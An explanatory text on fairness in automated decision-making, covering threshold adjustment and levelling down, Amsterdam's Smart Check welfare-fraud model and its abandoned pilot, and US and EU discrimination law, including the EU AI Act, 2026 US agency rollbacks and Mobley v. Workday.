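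Hardt, Price and Srebro compared equalised odds with equal opportunity on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The blog summary *Equality of opportunity in supervised learning* (2018) reports that equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Under equalised odds, the lender could no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers.

The same researchers also showed that adjusting thresholds can do very different things. They constructed two examples of a lender's score. In one, the score depends partly on the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals ethnicity but has no direct effect on repayment, so new thresholds would undo ethnic profiling. In the other, it depends partly on wealth, which differs between ethnic groups and does affect repayment, so new thresholds would compensate for a difference in wealth. The scores,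 outcomes and group memberships have exactly the same pattern in both examples, so these data alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Researchers have published hundreds of more elaborate methods. Cruz and Hardt suspected that many only seemed better because earlier comparisons had used different underlying models or enforced equality more strictly for some methods than for others. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys, using 20 combinations of training methods and fairness corrections. To compare the models fairly, they first removed the effect of any correction by choosing the thresholds that made each model most accurate. They then took the most accurate model for each dataset and adjusted its group thresholds to allow progressively smaller gaps in error rates.

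At every level of inequality, this model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others. Some alternatives were also much slower, and one took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. The result covers data in tables, not images or text. It also does not show that equal error rates are the right aim or that the labels are correct. Setting thresholds by race requires the organisation to use race in each decision, which the law may forbid.

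### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can compare many models and choose one that is about as accurate as the best but treats groups more equally, without using group membership in decisions. This is often possible because small training choices, such as how complex the model may become, can considerably change the gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each method partly for this reason.

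The welfare office in an earlier example had such a choice. The model that used only the state of the claimant's form would find as many wrong claims as the one that also used the district, without concentrating investigations on group B. The office would miss this alternative if it measured accuracy only against its biased labels.

A wide search can also make the chosen model look fairer than it is. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of five percentage points, and chance shifts each measured gap independently by about two points. The smallest measured gap would typically be only half a point. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on people whose data was not used in the search.

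### Equality by making one group worse off

Sometimes the easiest way to make two groups equal is to treat the better-off group worse, which philosophers call *levelling down*. The warehouse's software recommended 76% of the good workers in group A and 60% of those in group B. It gave only two scores, so the company would have to use a lottery to equalise these rates.

The computer could recommend another 286 people from group B at random, of whom about 57 would do well and 229 badly. Or it could randomly withdraw 103 recommendations from group A, 72 of them from good workers. If rejecting a good worker and recommending an unsuitable one count equally, the first option adds a net 172 errors and the second adds 41. A computer programmed to minimise errors under an equal-opportunity constraint would therefore withdraw recommendations from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

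Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods achieve equality by levelling down, or making some or all groups worse off, which defeats the purpose of helping disadvantaged people. They also found that researchers in the field do not do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice.

Their alternative is to limit the harm to each group instead of equalising it. The warehouse could require the software to recommend at least 70% of good workers in every group. It would then have to recommend 175 more people from group B, 35 of whom would do well, but nobody in group A would lose a recommendation. The other 140 recommendations would still be mistakes. The scores are too crude to identify the right people, so a better input would help group B more than any lottery.

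*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) replies to the objection with other principles of justice, such as giving priority to the worst-off or ensuring that everyone has enough. It also describes a rule that combines equality with a minimum for each group, which prevents the better-off group from being pushed down. But a different principle does not necessarily solve the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring the same share of each group to be above some minimum could be met by lowering that share in every group.

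*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down caused by the method from losses that a fixed budget makes unavoidable. The software originally recommended 780 people. If the warehouse had only that many vacancies, 175 more places for group B would mean 175 fewer for group A. Those places would go to other people, whereas the lottery withdrew 103 recommendations without giving them to anyone else. The objection to levelling down is therefore strongest where an organisation takes something away from one group without giving it to another.

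### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of the recommended safeguards on a real system. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved further investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

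The model that Amsterdam disclosed to journalists used 15 inputs and flagged welfare applications that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists past benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses among the inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow.

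The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that this label depended on subjective judgement.

The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. The table shows how Lighthouse's figures for the first model compare on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
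|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation worthy", and this difference in base rates explains much of the conflict between the measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

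To test the first model, the city applied it to applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

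The city corrected the model by reweighting applications. Among those worth investigating, it gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This almost removed the gap between the two groups in wrongly flagged people, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, and that the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong had grown too.

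### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the city's official description.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

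Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for live applications, because problems were far more common in the training data. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had chosen its weights to suit older data, and the mix of applicants may have changed since then. Chance could also have contributed. If 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 122 of the women and 100 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but the difference would not be statistically significant. The pilot shows that the correction did not reliably carry over to new applicants, but it is weaker evidence that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

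In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased in its own test. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the Pulitzer Center published its account.

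Critics thought the aim itself was wrong. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment, arguing it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier objections had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied.

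Berkers's objection is strong if the choice is only between Smart Check and the caseworkers, but it doesn't address de Zwart's question of whether the money should have gone to detecting fraud at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, similarly recalled a discussion about spending the money on more staff to contact residents in person.

### Human review

Smart Check could not reject anyone by itself. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application, a second officer investigated it if necessary, and an employee from another department made the decision. Staff also received training and instructions on how not to rely too heavily on the model. These steps could prevent a wrongful refusal, but an applicant might already have gone through a needless investigation before the final decision.

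Review can reduce the number of errors without reducing the relative gap between groups. Suppose officers had cleared half the wrongly flagged applicants in each group before investigating them. On the first model's figures, the share of applicants facing a needless investigation would fall from 13.7% to 6.9% for Dutch people and from 17.7% to 8.8% for non-Dutch people. The non-Dutch rate would still be about 30% higher. If officers were more willing to believe Dutch applicants, the relative gap would grow.

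Reviewers also need to see cases that the model did not flag. A doctor who looks only at patients with high scores will miss sick patients with low ones. Amsterdam partly allowed for this by letting staff refer unflagged applications for investigation.

The 2026 résumé-screening experiment and the British police inspection described earlier suggest that reviewers often fail to correct a model. They are more likely to do so if they record their own judgement before seeing the model's score and have information that the model lacks. An organisation can check whether review works by comparing, across groups, how often staff overrule the model and how often they are right to overrule it.

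The possibility of human correction does not necessarily reassure the people affected, either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council but continued the project after the council rejected it.

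### Deciding not to automate

In 2019, Rovatsos and colleagues raised the possibility that organisations should not use algorithms if they cannot remove the bias. They also noted that there was little research on whether corrections work in practice. Amsterdam has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, according to Harry Bodaar, one of its policy advisers.

Dutch organisations disagree about whether governments should use algorithms to profile welfare recipients. The Pulitzer Center reports that Algorithm Audit, which audits government systems, would allow this only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International opposes any public-sector use of AI for this purpose.

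Without a model, a city still has to decide whom to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Random checks would mean fewer visits and give every applicant the same chance of being chosen, but they would find fewer errors per visit than a good model. Caseworkers can consider circumstances that no form records, but they can also be prejudiced. Amsterdam knew about its caseworkers' bias only because it had tested them for comparison with the model.

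## What discrimination law asks of automated decisions

Amsterdam gave up its welfare model without a court order. When an organisation keeps using a biased model, the people it turns down may have to rely on discrimination law, most of which dates from before machine learning was widely used.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. An employer would normally be doing this if it gave its model each applicant's race, or chose postcodes as an input because they reveal race, even if the predictions were accurate. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended.

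The Supreme Court accepted impact claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black people disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991, Congress wrote such claims into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

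1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step, and a less discriminatory model could serve as the alternative in the third. The 1991 law also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex, so they cannot use separate thresholds for these groups in hiring.

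### When the model predicts its target well

If the warehouse company trained its software on managers' reviews that underrate group B, it could show at the second step that the software predicts those reviews accurately. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 article by Barocas and Selbst, argued that this might be enough. Courts and regulators had accepted that an employer can justify a selection method by showing that it predicts job performance, and machine learning is designed to find correlations that predict an outcome. A model could therefore pass this step by accurately reproducing past prejudice.

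Pauline Kim, another legal scholar, argued in 2017 that an employer should not be able to defend its model just by showing a correlation in its own data. In Kim's view, the employer should also have to show that neither the data nor the way it built the model had biased the result.

Older law gives this view some support. In 1975, the Supreme Court rejected a paper company's evidence that its employment tests worked, partly because the evidence relied on supervisors' rankings based on a vague standard. Under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, employers should check measures of job performance for anything that unfairly alters one group's scores. The warehouse's reviews would probably fail that check if group B packed more orders than group A at the same review score.

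In 2018, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein were more hopeful about proving discrimination by algorithms. An investigator can examine a model's target and training data more easily than a manager's motives, provided the law makes organisations keep and disclose that information. The hospital study described earlier supports this, because its researchers had such access and found a target that identified avoidable costs better and also selected more Black patients. Such a target would be strong evidence at the third step of an impact claim.

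### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that there was none.

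Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, even with accurate statistics. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if the data supported the difference, but the Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011.

Proxies can make it hard to tell direct from indirect discrimination. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, but at a normal height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that the placement would be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnicity. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which the company could not justify if a less harmful measure would have prevented the tampering.

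In 2020, a court in Bologna applied the rules on indirect discrimination to an algorithm. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, scored its riders on reliability and let those with high scores choose their shifts first. Riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost points, whatever their reason. The court found that this discriminated against riders who went on strike. Even accurate records of missed shifts could be a poor measure of reliability.

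By the same reasoning, accurate predictions of biased reviews should not be enough to justify the warehouse's software. Choosing good workers is a legitimate aim, but predicting biased reviews is a doubtful way to achieve it, and unnecessary if counting packed orders would work. Courts have rarely examined a trained model this closely, so the outcome of such a case is uncertain.

Discrimination law in both places also has gaps, because it generally protects only listed characteristics. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* warns that AI can sort people into new categories unrelated to those characteristics, which may be unfair but legal. An irregular income, for example, exposed people to Robodebt's false debts, but it is not usually a protected attribute.

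### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

People can usually bring a discrimination claim only after a decision has harmed them. Article 10 of the EU AI Act adds duties that developers must meet before a system goes into use. These duties cover the training and test data of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. They correspond fairly well to the six flaws described earlier, though the article does not list those flaws.

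| Flaw | Most relevant duty in Article 10 |
|---|---|
| The target is a convenient stand-in | Set out assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure |
| Labels come from past judgements | Manage labelling and annotation properly |
| Records exist only where someone looked | Consider how and where the data originated, and look for bias where a system's outputs affect its later inputs |
| A group is scarce | Use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for |
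| An input is less accurate for some people | Make the data as complete and free of errors as possible |
| An input is a proxy | Look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them |

The article does not set a maximum gap between groups or prescribe a test. Ceccon and colleagues object that developers must guess how to detect and reduce bias, and how much effort would satisfy a regulator.

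These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses discussed here, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

High-risk systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 10 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

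### Sensitive data for bias tests

To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs data on ethnicity. European privacy law specially protects this data, as it does data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not data on sex or age. Article 10 originally contained an exception to this protection for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI developed by others. Unlike the duties in Article 10, the exception already applies.

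The organisation may use such data only if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but lawmakers restored the strict test.

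These conditions suit an audit or a retraining better than separate thresholds for each ethnic group, because an organisation using such thresholds would need to know every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. The ban on sharing could make it harder for outsiders to check an organisation's results. Article 4a does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

### American agencies abandon impact claims

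While the EU was delaying new duties, the US government was withdrawing from enforcement of disparate-impact liability. President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It required agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending cases and existing court orders. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect depends on the law in each field.

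- **Programmes that receive federal money.** In December 2025, the Justice Department removed parts of its rules under Title VI, which forbids race discrimination in these programmes. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the department's reasoning that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Since 2001, individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under such rules, so they depend on agencies to act for them.
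- **Housing.** In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed deleting its impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court accepted impact claims in housing in 2015, so the proposal would not abolish them. But Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that courts would lose the department's test for who must prove what.
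- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted it as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July and removed a standard that, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, dated from 1977. Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes.

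In the main document on employment, an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has interpreted the law unconstitutionally. In the office's view, disparate-impact claims are lawful only to expose practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

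On this reading, the warehouse could defend itself easily, because predicting managers' reviews is a rational way to choose staff even if the reviews are somewhat biased. The opinion also calls the EEOC's rules on validating tests unlawful, and those rules include the 1978 guidelines' check on biased measures of performance. Rejected applicants would have to rely on the third step and prove that an alternative, such as counting orders, works equally well.

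The opinion is not a court ruling. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, explains that it neither changes Title VII nor stops individuals from bringing disparate impact claims. However, it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

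### State laws

Many states have their own disparate-impact rules, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes. For lending, Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. Some states also have rules specifically for algorithms. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute.

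A national employer or lender may therefore still need to check for disparate impact, whatever federal agencies do. But the 2025 executive order also required the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules or whether those rules violate the Constitution.

### The case against impact liability, and the case for it

Opponents argue that impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. They most often cite New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared an impact claim. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so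 employers are always at risk. According to the executive order, fear of lawsuits has kept employers from using sound tests of ability.

The order also says that impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This is an exaggeration, because applicants must identify the practice that caused the difference, and employers can win by showing that they need that practice.

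The best argument for impact liability is that people can suffer serious discrimination even if nobody intended it. There is no evidence that anyone chose cost as the hospital model's target in order to harm Black patients. A law that covered only hidden intent would probably not apply to that case or to most of the others described so far. Supporters also appeal to precedent, and NCLC points to 50 years in which Congress, courts and regulators accepted impact claims in credit.

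An employer can reduce a disparity without favouring any group. If the warehouse replaced biased reviews with order counts, it would measure work better and give nobody extra points for race. However, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that compared 50 models and picked the one with the smallest racial gap might therefore face a claim of disparate treatment. Kim argued in 2017 that the New Haven ruling does not forbid such changes, because choosing a better model for future applicants takes no result away from anyone. An employer would have a stronger defence if it could show that the new model also predicts performance better.

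### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

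Workday was not the employer, so the first dispute was over whether Mobley could sue it. Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. Mobley alleged that companies had given Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which their own staff used to do. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that, if this was true, Workday could be liable as an agent. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The EEOC had supported Mobley's right to sue, a year before the executive order led it to stop pursuing impact cases itself.

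In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from September 2020 onwards and did not get a recommendation. Workday had told the court that its software was used in 1.1 billion rejections during that period, so the group could be very large. Lin allowed lawyers to notify these applicants, but did not find that the software had put older applicants at a disadvantage.

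The next major ruling came on 22 June 2026, less than two weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. These claims do not depend on how courts read Title VII. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

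All these rulings concern which claims can proceed and on whose behalf. The case was still unresolved in August, when The Spokesman-Review published *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). Workday calls the allegations false, saying that its software does not make hiring decisions and considers only qualifications, not protected attributes. Even if that is correct, it does not settle an impact claim, because a gap in employment can count against an applicant's qualifications and also reveal an illness. Mobley's own rejections do not prove that the software was biased either. To show that, the plaintiffs will need figures on how often it recommended applicants from each group, and Workday and its customers hold much of that data.
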